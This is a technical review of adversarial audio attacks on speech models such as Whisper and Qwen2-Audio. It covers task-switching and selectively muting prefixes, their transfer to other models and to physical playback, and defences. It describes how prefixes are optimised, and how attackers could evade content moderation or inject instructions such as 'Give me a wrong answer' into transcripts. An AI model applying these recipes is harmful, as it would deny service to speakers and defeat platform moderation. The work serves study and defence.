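For the task-control attack, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio English speech and the prompt "Translate the speech into French." The prefix had to make the model write an English transcript instead. Raina and Gales did the reverse with Whisper.

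An attacker can train the prefix with the earlier recipe by swapping the tasks. The attacker saves the transcript that the model writes when the prompt is "Transcribe the speech.", then optimises the prefix to make that text probable when the prompt asks for a French translation.

The 3.2-second prefix gives the attacker 51,200 samples to adjust, five times as many as the 0.64-second prefixes for Whisper. The objective does not limit the prefix's amplitude.

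With the prefix, P(en) was about 96%, so nearly all the output was in English even though the prompt asked for French. The word error rate against the correct English transcripts was between 6.3% and 7.2%, only one to two percentage points higher than the 5.2% measured without the prefix when the prompt asked for a transcript.

Word error rate is a better measure here than it was for the attack on Whisper, because a transcript has essentially one correct wording. A rate near 7% means that the model was transcribing. The rate would have been far higher if the prefix had only made the model write other English text, such as a summary, a paraphrase or an answer to the speaker.

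The two measures also help to explain each other. A P(en) of 96% might suggest that 4% of the recordings still came out in French. French text scores about 100% against an English reference, so the overall error rate would then be about

0.96 × 5.2 + 0.04 × 100 = 9.0%

The measured rates are lower. Even if every extra error came from recordings that stayed in French, those recordings could contain only about 1% to 2% of the words. The rest of the missing 4% probably comes from uncertainty in LangDetect, since a sentence that is short or full of names gives it little evidence.

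That means almost no recordings could have kept the original task, whereas a large share did under Raina and Gales's weaker attacks on Whisper. But this prefix is long and its objective has no loudness limit, so the right comparison is their strong prefix, which switched about 98% of French recordings.

Transcription is probably an easier task to switch to than translation, because every word of the target is in the recording and speech models have usually been trained extensively on transcription. A prefix that switches a model from transcription to translation has to make it produce words that nobody said. The French, German, Russian and Korean results for Whisper show that this can go badly wrong even when the output is in the right language.

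The same prefix also worked when the prompt asked for a Chinese translation, which the training had not included. The prefix must therefore do more than cancel the word "French". It either affects something the two requests have in common or favours English transcripts so strongly that the language named in the prompt hardly matters. This is a limited test of transfer, because the two prompts differ only in the language named at the end.

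### Training on the model's outputs or on human transcripts

The recipe above uses the model's own transcripts as targets. Ma and colleagues also trained prefixes on LibriSpeech's human transcripts, which trains the prefix toward a slightly different goal.

As with Whisper, a prefix trained on the model's own outputs only has to reproduce the effect of changing the prompt. A prefix trained on human transcripts also has to correct the words the model gets wrong, about one in twenty at an error rate of 5.2%. One fixed sound can't correct different mistakes in thousands of recordings, so that part of the objective is mostly wasted. Human transcripts may also differ from the model's in punctuation and capitals, and Qwen2-Audio sometimes opens with a phrase such as "The original content of this audio is:", which the scoring software removes. Ma and colleagues expected the model's own outputs to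 make training easier because they match its style.

Human transcripts are correct, but at this error rate the model makes few mistakes that a prefix could learn. Human references might be a better target for tasks the model does poorly, if the attacker can get them.

The preprint reports identical figures for a prefix trained on the model's outputs in one experiment and a prefix trained on human transcripts in another. One of the labels is probably wrong, so it is hard to say which method worked better. The main result holds either way, because every reported error rate for the switch from translation to transcription is within two points of the rate when the text prompt asks for transcription.

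Not needing human transcripts matters more to an attacker in practice than the difference in scores. The attacker could replace "Transcribe the speech." with any request that the model can carry out and leave the rest of the recipe unchanged. Whether the recipe would work for tasks less similar to transcription has to be tested, and near-verbatim transcription is the easiest task to start with.

### Silencing one language and sparing another

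A prefix that silences every recording is easy to notice, because the service stops working. Ma and colleagues therefore trained prefixes that act only on recordings with a chosen property, either the speaker's gender or the language of the speech. They call this a selective attack. For languages, the training target depends on the recording:

- If the speech is in the language to be silenced, the target is the end token alone.
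- If it is in the language to be spared, the target is the model's ordinary transcript.

The attacker optimises a single prefix on a pooled set of recordings in both languages. The prefix is the same every time and the model gets no label for the target, so only the speech that follows can determine whether the model stops or transcribes.

A prefix that ignored the speech could not do this. Suppose it gave the end token the same probability p before every recording, and half the recordings were in each language. The average loss on the first token would be at least

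−½ · ln p − ½ · ln(1 − p)

If the end token has the same probability p after both languages, the loss is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. Greedy search would then silence either both languages or neither. To bring the loss close to zero, the prefix has to make the end token probable after one language and improbable after the other.

Ma and colleagues tested four set-ups on recordings from FLEURS: silencing English while sparing French, the reverse, and the same two with Mandarin in place of French. The first set-up silenced 85.4% of the English recordings and none of the French ones, and the attack worked even better with Mandarin. Since no French output was empty, the 2.3-point rise in the French word error rate must come from wrong, missing or added words in transcripts that otherwise look normal.

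The reverse attack did much more damage to the language it was meant to spare. When the prefix silenced French and spared English, the word error rate on English more than tripled, from 5.6% to 19.0%, whereas the spared French recordings in the first set-up had only about a fifth more errors than usual. Silencing one English recording in seven would raise the English error rate by the same amount.

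| Silenced | Spared | Error rate on the spared language, no prefix | With prefix | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 10.3% | 12.6% | 2.3 |
| French | English | 5.6% | 19.0% | 13.4 |

"Spared" here means only that the model still produces text. A test that counted only empty outputs could miss most of this damage, because a transcript with one word in five wrong would still pass. The asymmetry also suggests that results for one direction of a language pair may not hold for the other. It might come from the particular prefix, since another training run could produce a different balance between the two languages, or from how Qwen2-Audio represents them. Repeating each set-up with several random starting points would help separate these explanations.

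FLEURS contains the same sentences in both languages, so the prefix can't succeed by reacting to the topic. But the speakers differ between languages, and the recording conditions may too. The prefix could partly depend on a microphone or background hiss that is more common in the English recordings. Testing it on English and French speech from another collection would show whether it depends on the language itself.

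Ma and colleagues evaluated each prefix only on the two languages it was trained with. The training objective doesn't specify what the model should do with a third language, such as German, so the model might transcribe it, stop, or do something in between, depending on the recording. In a service whose users speak many languages, the attack could therefore be less selective than it was in the two-language tests.

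If the selectivity holds up, the attack is harder to notice than general muting. An operator who checks the service in French would see slightly worse transcripts but no failures, while English speakers would get no transcripts. Ma and colleagues warn that attackers could use muting to keep harmful speech away from a platform's moderation, and that selective versions could deny service to particular groups.

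### Newer models

As with Whisper, the attacker needs white-box access to compute the prefix. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who can't see inside the deployed model, so the attack works only if the service uses an open model such as Qwen2-Audio, or if a prefix computed on one model also works on another.

Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba released in 2024, is also an older model. *AU-Harness* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating audio language models, already covers Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Researchers have kept using Qwen2-Audio, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) attacks it again. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test on these newer models in which audio switches the task from translation to transcription, or silences the model for one language but not another.

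There is evidence that audio can override written instructions in newer models. Chen and colleagues computed altered recordings for 13 models, including Voxtral-Mini, Phi-4-Multimodal, Google's Gemma-3n and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio. The attacker could not see the user's instruction. For each target response, they trained the audio on 100 instructions and tested it on 100 others. On average, it produced the intended behaviour 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of behaviour. This tested unseen instructions more broadly than the step from French to Chinese in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

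But the attacker chose one response in advance, such as refusing the request, giving false information or passing on a malicious link, and made the model write it whatever the user asked. A task switch needs a different correct output for every recording, so the model has to keep processing the speech while ignoring the instruction. Forcing a fixed response therefore doesn't show that a newer model could be made to transcribe when its prompt says to translate.

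In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) trained universal audio prefixes of about one second against 13 open speech recognition models. The prefixes can force a fixed transcript, spoil the transcript generally, or insert a few chosen words at the start and let the rest of the speech come through, but they do not change the recogniser's task. Inserting words succeeded in 97.6% of digital tests on average, and the inserted words could affect a later task indirectly. If a company sends the transcripts to a separate language model that summarises meetings, the words can form an instruction that the model may follow. The attacker would then control the language model through a transcript that someone could inspect, whereas a speech language model has no such intermediate transcript.

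The closest match to the switch from translation to transcription comes from systems built only for translation. *When Translators Refuse to Translate* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an "untranslation" attack, in which altered French speech makes a French-to-English system output French. The paper also presents a universal version that worked in physical-world tests. These results suggest that several kinds of model can fail by leaving speech untranslated. They can't show how much protection a written prompt adds, because users of these translators choose languages rather than write instructions.

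## What an attacker needs and what blocks the attack

A speech model is easiest to attack through an uploaded recording. The uploader controls the whole file, can spend hours preparing it, and can listen to the result before sending it. Olivier and Raj give the example of an online platform that transcribes uploads and removes hateful content. An uploader who corrupts the transcript gets past the filter, while people still hear the original words.

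A language confusion attack would suit that uploader. If Whisper turns Lithuanian speech into a jumble of Lithuanian and Serbian, a filter will recognise few words. Forcing a translation is less useful, because an English translation of a French threat would get past a filter with only French word lists, but not one that also covers English.

Olivier and Raj also mention two ways to harm other people. An attacker could make Whisper find hateful words in someone's harmless recording, so that a platform removes it, or corrupt a text collection that a company is building from Whisper transcripts. If the attacker used forced translation for the second, French recordings would enter the collection as fluent English text, and anyone checking only for garbled output would miss the error.

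In a live call or lecture, the attacker may be a bystander with a loudspeaker. If the attack switches French captions to English, viewers who read only French can't use them, and the operator might mistake the change for an ordinary fault.

### Access to the weights

An attacker can download Whisper's weights, which is enough if a service runs an unmodified copy. Many services don't disclose what they run, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a public model and hope it transfers to the hidden one.

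Attacks that control language or task are still assumed to work on models whose internals the attacker can't see. Olivier and Raj computed and tested their language attack on the same model, and Raina and Gales did the same with their prefixes that make a model translate. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* lists attacks on such models as an open question.

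Other attacks do transfer, sometimes with loud noise. *DUAP* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2026) computed one universal noise using Whisper-small and several speaker-recognition models, then tested it on commercial speech recognition services. At least half the characters were wrong in 84% of recordings at both Tencent and Alibaba, and in 60% at iFlytek. The signal-to-noise ratio was about −7 dB, so the noise had 2.2 times the norm of the speech. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise at the quieter level of 0 dB raised Whisper-small's word error rate to 52%, so much of the damage may come from loudness alone.

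Quieter perturbations can also transfer. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered speech features instead of the waveform. A speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, the attacker shifts the vectors slightly, and a vocoder (a network that turns vectors back into sound) rebuilds the speech. They computed each alteration on Whisper-small, which took about ten seconds per recording. The word error rate was 75% on that model, 53% on Whisper-large and about 40% on two recognisers with a different design. Ten volunteers compared the altered recordings with the originals and heard no difference in 86% of the pairs.

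Attacks may transfer because different speech encoders are sensitive to similar changes. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked several encoders at once and looked for a direction that the encoders' gradients shared. On 30 recordings, a perturbation along that direction alone gave a word error rate of 155% with HuBERT, one of the encoders. The full attack reached 192%, but only 26% with the shared part removed.

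These attacks only had to cause errors. To make an unknown model detect Serbian or translate, the perturbation has to push it toward one particular result. An uploader who wants to evade a filter doesn't need that precision, and would do better against an unknown model with a general attack than with one that targets the language or task.

A demonstration by Liu and colleagues suggests that a prefix made for one speech recogniser may not work on another. They asked a voice assistant built on Whisper for the capital of the United States while a loudspeaker played a prefix that inserted "Give me a wrong answer" into the transcript. The assistant answered Albuquerque. Zoom was transcribing the same conversation, and its transcript contained only the question. They take this as evidence that people wouldn't notice the prefix, but it also means that a prefix made for Whisper had no visible effect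 on Zoom's recogniser.

### From a file to a room

The attacker also has to get the sound to the model intact. An upload may be compressed, and a sound played in a room reaches the microphone with echoes and background noise. The papers on language and task attacks tested only altered audio files.

| Attack | Altered files | Loudspeaker and microphone | Compression or phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
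| Language confusion on Whisper | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Translating prefix on Whisper | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Task switch on Qwen2-Audio | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Words inserted by a prefix, Liu and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Untested |

Olivier and Raj wrote that using their attacks as people speak was "not doable at this time".

Liu and colleagues' 2026 work is the best evidence of how far universal prefixes have come since. They prepare a prefix for the room by distorting it at random during training, so that the optimiser can only keep features that survive. Each time, the software:

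1. adds up to two seconds of silence before and after the prefix;
2. applies the echo of a real room, drawn from 271 measured ones;
3. removes the lowest and highest frequencies, as a cheap loudspeaker would;
4. adds random noise 20 to 25 dB below the prefix.

They also start from an ordinary sound, either a phone notification or a car horn, and penalise the prefix for straying from it.

A phone played the victim's speech in the indoor tests, and the car's speakers played it in the car tests. In both settings, a portable loudspeaker played the prefix and a laptop recorded everything. The table gives the share of recordings in which the transcript began with the attacker's phrase, such as "Do not respond" or "Unlock the front door". OmniASR is a family of multilingual speech recognisers from Meta.

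| Place | Background noise | Whisper base | Whisper large-v3-turbo | OmniASR, 300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Apartment with a loud air conditioner | 60 dB | 90% | 84% | 92% |
| Car, engine off | 46 dB | 97% | – | 100% |
| Car, idling | 50 dB | 100% | – | 97% |
| Car at 40 to 50 mph | 66 dB | 83% | – | 77% |

Prefixes that replaced the whole transcript with a fixed sentence succeeded in 89.5% of tests on average. Liu and colleagues also played prefixes while five people talked freely to a laptop running Whisper base. They report high success for all five, including speakers whose accents were not in the training data.

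An attacker could use a universal prefix outside the laboratory, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker stood 20 cm from the laptop for inserted phrases and 10 cm for fixed sentences. Direct sound loses 6 dB with each doubling of distance, so the same prefix played from two metres would arrive about 20 dB weaker than from 20 cm. The attacker could play it louder to compensate, but people in the room would hear it.

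The indoor tests also used only two speech recordings, repeated many times, which may explain why the rest of the transcript appeared more accurate over the air than in digital tests. Whisper base got 0.9% of the remaining words wrong in the office, compared with 12.7% when Liu and colleagues attached a prefix digitally to the full LibriSpeech test set.

The prefixes didn't pass for ordinary sounds either. Twenty people rated clips for naturalness from 1 to 5 without knowing that some were attacks. Real environmental sounds averaged 4.1 and the prefixes between 2.4 and 2.9. The listeners wore headphones and had been asked to judge each sound, so people in a meeting would probably listen less closely.

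Timing still matters, though less than it did for earlier attacks. In the live tests, the prefix played as someone began to speak or during a pause. The prefix's length also matters. With the amplitude limit at 2% of full scale, a one-second prefix inserted the phrase in 98.7% of files for Whisper base, compared with 45.5% for a half-second prefix.

A phone line is harder for an attacker than the rooms. Liu and colleagues never tested a low-pass filter with a cutoff below 4,000 Hz, while a traditional phone line carries little above about 3,400 Hz. They name audio compression such as MP3 as a possible defence but give no results for it. An attacker who uploads audio can compress a copy first and check whether the attack survives, but the platform may compress it again with different settings.

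Liu and colleagues used only English speech and didn't try to change the detected language or the task. Inserting the same phrase every time is also easier than producing a different translation for each recording. The untranslation attack on French-to-English systems worked in physical tests, but nobody appears to have tested whether a prefix played through a loudspeaker can still make Whisper translate. Raina and Gales's strongest prefix may not fit in an audio file.

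### Settings the operator controls

Naming the language takes the language token out of the attacker's reach and probably removes most of the damage.

Fixing the language token harms users whose language the operator doesn't know. When Peng and colleagues gave Whisper the Mandarin token for English speech, the error rate was above 90%. A platform that set the token to French for everyone would cause roughly the same failure for its Danish users that an attacker is trying to cause.

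Asking users to pick their language protects honest users from this attack. But an uploader trying to evade moderation could choose a false language from the menu, such as Serbian, without needing adversarial audio. For moderation, the operator has to get the language from something the uploader doesn't control, or at least compare the uploader's choice with the language the model detects and send mismatches to a human reviewer.

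An operator can partly limit the attack by comparing scores only for a shortlist of languages the service expects, as Peng and colleagues did with Mandarin and English. If the shortlist is Danish, German and English, an attacker can't force Serbian but can still try to force German.

The operator can defend the task by checking the language of the output. P(en) was 0.0% for Whisper's French transcripts without an attack and 98.2% with the strong prefix, so almost any threshold between the two would catch nearly every switched recording. This check has an advantage over defences that clean up the sound, because the attacker can't avoid English output without giving up the goal of the attack.

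An alarm for English output works less well for a speech language model. Without an attack, Qwen2-Audio often failed to translate into French when asked, and P(en) was 17.5% for French and 32.0% for Chinese. The alarm would therefore go off for roughly one unattacked recording in six when the requested language is French, and one in three when it is Chinese. Speakers who mix languages would also set it off.

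The check also does nothing when English is the expected output. If an attack makes Whisper transcribe French speech that it was set to translate, the French text reveals the switch. If the speech is in English, transcription and translation both produce English text, so an attack that switches between them changes little.

For some languages, the operator can also restrict the decoder's vocabulary. Peng and colleagues made Whisper write Russian by allowing only Cyrillic tokens, and the same restriction would stop a prefix from making the model write English. However, the model could no longer write names and brands in Latin script, and the method can't separate French from English because they share an alphabet.

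Blocking special tokens, which Liu and colleagues suggest as a defence for Whisper, is weaker for this purpose. It could make muting harder by stopping the end token from coming first, but it wouldn't stop a translating prefix, which works without the decoder writing the translate token.

Liu and colleagues also suggest running two kinds of decoder on the same speech and rejecting the result if they disagree. This could expose a switch to English, provided the second decoder only transcribes. However, an attacker with the weights of both could try to fool them together. Sun and colleagues found that the gradients for speech recognition and speaker recognition were nearly perpendicular, so they could pursue both goals with one noise. Two transcription decoders might behave differently, but adding a second model doesn't necessarily block the attack.

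### Models with less to switch

An operator who needs only transcripts could choose a recogniser that can't translate, because an attack can only trigger tasks the model has learned.

However, leaving translation out of the training data may not entirely prevent it. Whisper can translate English speech into Russian and German, though OpenAI never trained it to do so. A multilingual model trained only on transcripts might also translate after a successful attack on its language token.

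A model that performs fewer tasks isn't harder to attack in other ways. Liu and colleagues inserted a phrase into 94% to nearly 100% of transcripts from three versions of Wav2Vec2, which only transcribes, and into 98% of transcripts from large-v3-turbo, a faster variant of Whisper large-v3.

Single-language models also remove the language choice. In *BuzzASR*, Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 separately for 102 languages, using at most 100 hours of transcribed speech for each. Their aim was accuracy rather than security. For 77 of the 102 languages, the best fine-tuned model beat the original, and the median character error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%.

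The original was at least as good on the other 25 languages, so an operator would give up accuracy there. The operator also has to know the language before choosing a model. If an automatic detector makes that choice, the attacker can target the detector instead, and using the wrong model would probably do as much harm as using the wrong token.

Fine-tuning may not erase the original model's abilities either. Each of these models starts from Whisper's weights, which were trained partly on translation. Singh and colleagues also replaced the vocabulary with one built from text in the target language. The decoder would then have to assemble many English words from small fragments, which should make English output more awkward but still possible. An operator could measure the remaining risk by computing a translating prefix on a fine-tuned French model and checking P(en).

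### Adding random noise

Randomized smoothing defends against an attack by adding random noise to the recording before recognition. Louder random noise can drown out the attacker's faint, precisely tuned perturbation. Whisper copes fairly well with random noise, so Olivier and Raj expected the method to suit it. They tested it on Whisper base at two noise levels, given by σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each sample.

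| Noise | WER, no attack | WER, attack at 35 dB | WER, attack at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

The weaker noise did better in every column. Against the 35 dB perturbation, it undid about 63% of the damage, but it nearly tripled errors on clean speech. A service that rarely faces attacks would still have this higher error rate across all its clean recordings. For speech with an average strength of 0.05, noise at σ = 0.02 is 8 dB fainter than the speech and about 22 times as strong as the 35 dB perturbation.

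These were untargeted attacks on English speech, so the results don't establish any protection for language detection or task selection. The noise might weaken a language confusion attack, which is even fainter, at 45 dB. The noise might also cause wrong detections by itself in languages that Whisper barely recognises, which tests on English can't detect.

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee, and language detection fits it well because it is a choice from a fixed list. The operator runs detection on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gives that answer, no added perturbation can change it as long as its norm is below

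σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, for example 2.33 at p = 0.99. With σ = 0.02, the protected norm is 0.047. A five-second recording with an average strength of 0.05 has a norm of 14.1, and a perturbation at 45 dB has a norm of 0.079, so Olivier and Raj's language attack falls outside the guarantee. To cover it, about 99.997% of the noisy copies would have to agree, and confirming that would take tens of thousands of runs. Smoothing may well protect beyond what the guarantee covers, but only a test against the language attack can show how far.

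Noise is a less natural defence against an adversarial prefix. The strong translating prefix had an amplitude limit 100 times σ, so noise at this level might hardly mask it.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Liao and colleagues compared eight defences on Whisper-small. Four are forms of adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked recordings with their correct transcripts. The others process the sound before recognition and include a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies; WaveGuard, which transforms the audio; and AudioPure, which cleans it with a generative model. The table gives word error rates on English speech for the muting prefix and for Liao and colleagues' own attack through a vocoder.

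| Defence | No attack | Muting prefix | Vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7 to 5.9% | 5.9 to 6.1% | 67.2 to 71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

Seven of the eight almost cancel the muting prefix. This is encouraging for operators worried about translating prefixes, since attackers make both in much the same way. But Liao and colleagues computed the muting prefix on the unprotected model, and an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the optimisation. Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they trained their prefixes through random frequency filters, and the prefixes still worked after playback in a room. The near-complete protection in the table may therefore hold only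 against attackers who haven't prepared for the filter.

The vocoder attack gets through all eight defences, but the attacker must compute it separately for each recording, so it suits uploaded audio better than live speech.

None of these tests measured language or task control. Liao and colleagues even left the language and task tokens out of their attack's objective and scored only the words. Their Mandarin results are a warning against assuming that a defence carries over between languages. AudioPure raised the character error rate on clean Mandarin from 6.3% to 27.7%, whereas it barely affected clean English. (The same defence scored 6.0% on Mandarin with the muting prefix, so the 27.7% may be a mistake.)

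Zhang and colleagues built the defence into the speech tokenizer, the component that converts speech for a language model. They trained a new tokenizer, ROSETok, on noisy speech to match the internal vectors that Whisper's encoder produces for the clean version. They then tuned it on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack. They evaluated how well it reconstructs speech and supports later understanding, but not whether a model keeps to the requested language or task. In principle the approach could help with both, because it tries to stop the perturbation before it reaches the language model. An operator can't simply add it to Whisper, because Whisper's decoder uses the encoder's vectors directly.

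Liu and colleagues discuss several defences against their own prefixes but give no figures. They report that steady white noise hardly reduces the success rate, while short clicks or claps over the prefix reduce it noticeably. They also point out that reuse is a weakness of universal attacks. A service could compare the first second of many recordings and flag a sound that keeps recurring. Ordinary notification tones recur too, so the service would have to tolerate false alarms or ignore the kind of sound that the prefixes imitate.

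## Why audio can outweigh the instructions given to the decoder

An adversarial audio prefix can make Whisper translate without changing any token the operator set in its prompt. Three explanations fit the published results. The transcribe token may be only one piece of evidence among several about which task to perform, the prefix may act like spoken words or like a token, and the first English words may keep the rest of the output in English. These are still hypotheses because the groups that built the attacks mostly measured how well the attacks work, and more than one could be true.

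### What each attack changes

| Attack | Effect on the prompt | Perturbation | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language confusion on Whisper | Puts a wrong language token in it | Faint noise over the whole recording | From the true language to English, Tagalog or Serbian |
| Translating prefix on Whisper | None | Sound before the speech | From transcribing French, German, Russian or Korean to translating it into English |
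| Task switch on Qwen2-Audio | None | Sound before the speech | From translating English into French to transcribing it |

Both task switches, from transcription to translation and the reverse, end in English text. Wu and colleagues' "untranslation" attack makes a French-to-English system output French, but this is only a partial exception because that system was built solely to translate.

Whisper's decoder was also trained to produce English text for about 564,000 of its 681,000 hours of training audio (83%), whatever language the speaker used. Switching the output to English may therefore take a smaller perturbation than switching it to any other language.

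The language confusion attack doesn't settle this. Olivier and Raj found that the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true and target languages, but they reported this for speech in languages with little training data, such as Armenian and Lithuanian, and didn't break it down by target language. Serbian was the most damaging target for most source languages, but not for Danish or Indonesian.

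The attacks also differ in their objectives. A language confusion attack succeeds once the wrong language token is in the prompt, and its objective doesn't reward readable text. The attacker trains a translating prefix on whole English sentences, so one would expect better output from it. A fairer comparison would use a prefix that makes Whisper write good Russian for English speech while the prompt still contains the tokens for English and transcription. Whisper has the ability this would require, since Peng and colleagues got it to translate English into Russian by changing the language token.

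### The prompt as evidence

One hypothesis is that Whisper's decoder uses the language and task tokens as evidence about the next word, alongside the audio and the words already written. An audio prefix could then outweigh the transcribe token by providing strong enough evidence for English.

Whisper's encoder never receives the prompt, so it gives the decoder the same vectors whether the operator asked for a transcript or a translation. For French speech, the decoder has to be able to produce either French or English text from those vectors.

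In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the encoder's vectors are for the same sentence in two languages. They matched each vector in one recording to the most similar vector in the other, averaged the similarities, did the same in the opposite direction and combined the two averages. They then checked whether a recording's translation scored higher than other sentences.

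Names and loanwords sound alike in many languages, so they could make translations easy to match by sound alone. Shim and colleagues therefore built a test set without them, pairing English, French or German with Mandarin or Japanese. Each language pair had 67 to 108 sentences, so guessing would rank the right translation first only about 1% of the time. Matching sentences by their representations in the last layers of Whisper large-v2's encoder still did far better than chance.

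Shim and colleagues also compared two open models of similar size that were built like Whisper. In its final layer, the model trained on translation matched translated sentences better than the one trained without it, which matched them only weakly. Training on translation therefore seems to make the encoder represent meaning in a way that languages share. If so, the encoder does much of the work of translating French speech before the decoder writes anything, and a prefix may only have to change the output language. Shim and colleagues cite an earlier study that found English-centred representations in encoders of this kind, which would help explain the direction of the task switches. They didn't test the task token.

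The encoder's vectors may also favour particular languages before the prompt has any effect. Shim and colleagues transcribed Javanese using the last of the encoder's 32 layers, and one example output contained many Indonesian words. Using layer 29 instead gave text closer to the Javanese sounds and lowered the character error rate from 41.3% to 36.1%.

The decoder gives the language token a lot of weight through its attention heads, units that each calculate how much to draw on every earlier token. In *Attention-Guided Adaptation for Code-Switching Speech Recognition*, Aditya, Rohmatillah and colleagues (2023) examined the 144 such heads in Whisper-small, using Mandarin-English speech and a prompt with both language tokens. In 110 heads, the two language tokens together got more weight than all the other tokens combined. A head that spread its weight evenly over the tokens available at each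 step would give the language tokens only about 23% in a 20-token sequence.

However, a large weight doesn't prove a large influence, and Aditya and colleagues didn't switch off any heads to see what changed. They trained small added layers to direct each word's weight to the token for its own language, but this lowered the mixed error rate only from 15.1% to 14.4% on mostly Mandarin speech. Their count also grouped the task token with the ordinary words, so it doesn't measure how much the heads use "transcribe" or "translate".

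The language token doesn't always control Whisper's output. When Peng and colleagues gave Whisper English speech with the Mandarin token, it produced Mandarin translations. But in Rahman's tests, Whisper wrote Bengali speech in the script used for Hindi even with the correct token. *Beyond WER* reports similar problems in pilot runs on Uzbek, Swahili and Danish, where Whisper large-v2 often got the language completely wrong or used nonstandard spellings.

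The hypothesis can be written as a sum. For French speech, compare a likely English next word with a likely French one:

ln [P(English word) / P(French word)] ≈ a + b + c

Here a, b and c are the contributions of the prompt, the audio and the words written so far. The real network may not simply add them. Suppose that without a prefix the odds against English are 1,000 to 1, which makes the total −6.9. A prefix that adds 4 to b reduces those odds to about 18 to 1, and the decoder still writes French. A prefix that adds 8 makes English about three times as probable as French, so a gradual change in the evidence can cause an abrupt change in the output.

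This could also explain why a weak prefix switches some recordings but not others. French may have a small lead on some recordings and a large one on others. The shares of English output for the three French prefixes were 42.9%, 62.4% and 98.2%. If the leads follow a normal distribution and each prefix pushes every recording equally hard, the weak prefix's push would be 0.18 standard deviations below the average lead, the middle one's 0.32 above it and the strong one's 2.10 above it.

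On these assumptions, every recording that the weak prefix switches should also switch with the middle one. Raina and Gales could check this from outputs they already have. If the sets switched by the two prefixes were unrelated, only about 27% of recordings would be in both, instead of about 43%. A low overlap would suggest that each prefix works on its own kind of recording and that how close a recording was to switching matters less.

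If the hypothesis is right, a weak prefix should also work better on languages that Whisper knows poorly. *Beyond WER* measured the decoder's confidence in 20 languages, from German with 13,344 training hours to Basque with 21. In languages with fewer hours, the decoder tended to give its chosen word pieces lower probabilities and spread more probability over the alternatives. Transcription should therefore have a smaller lead for the prefix to overcome in these languages. Raina and Gales's results on four languages can't test this, because their strong prefixes switched more than 95% of the output in all four.

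A more direct experiment would play an audio prefix that induces translation at increasing volume and record the log-odds that the first word is English, once with the transcribe token and once with the translate token. If the prompt and the audio are separate evidence that adds up, the two curves should rise in parallel. If the prefix acts like a translate token, it should raise the log-odds much less when the translate token is already present.

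### Changing the meaning and keeping the language

Attacks can also stop a speech translation system from translating its input. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, attacked Meta's Seamless and NVIDIA's Canary, which use a token to set the output language. Without changing that token, they made the systems output a chosen phrase, such as "Shame on you", instead of a translation of the speech.

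They computed a separate noise for each recording. When they wanted the phrase in several languages, they added up the loss for each one:

minimise Σ_l loss(phrase in language l | x + δ, token for l)

The test paired each of 12 recordings with each of five phrases, giving 60 cases per output language. A case counted as a success if the output was close enough in meaning to the phrase, with the threshold set by comparing the phrase with six paraphrases. The table shows the number of successes out of 60 for the large version of Seamless.

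| Languages in the loss | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |

When the loss included four languages but not Italian or Spanish, the attack still worked almost as well for those two as for English. The noise had evidently moved the encoder's output toward the meaning of the phrase, which the decoder could express in whichever language the language token specified. When the loss included only English, much of the effect was specific to English.

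These results suggest that sound doesn't overpower tokens in general. The perturbation overrides whatever its objective tells the attacker to change, which was the meaning for Seamless and the output language for Whisper. (The success score compares meanings, so an output that slipped into English might still pass if the scoring model handles both languages.)

The table also suggests a way to strengthen the prefixes for Whisper. Raina and Gales trained each prefix on speech in a single language, a setup similar to the first row. A prefix trained on French, German, Russian and Korean together might rely less on the details of any one language, and could then be tested on Italian.

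### The prefix as speech or as a token

Another hypothesis is that the prefix acts as spoken English words, which the decoder transcribes before continuing in English. The prefix might instead have the same effect inside the decoder as the translate token.

The closest parallel is the muting prefix, which Raina and colleagues call an acoustic realisation of Whisper's end token, meaning a sound that has the same effect as the token. When the prefix worked on the medium model, the first output token was far more sensitive to it than to the speech, with gradient norms of 3,371 for the prefix and 143 for the speech. When it failed, the norms were 314 and 803.

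However, the prefix is not literally a spoken end token. Every version of Whisper can recognise a spoken word, but a prefix made for the tiny or medium model muted none of the recordings on the other sizes tested. Raina and colleagues' explanation is that the end token has no real sound, so training finds a different substitute for each model.

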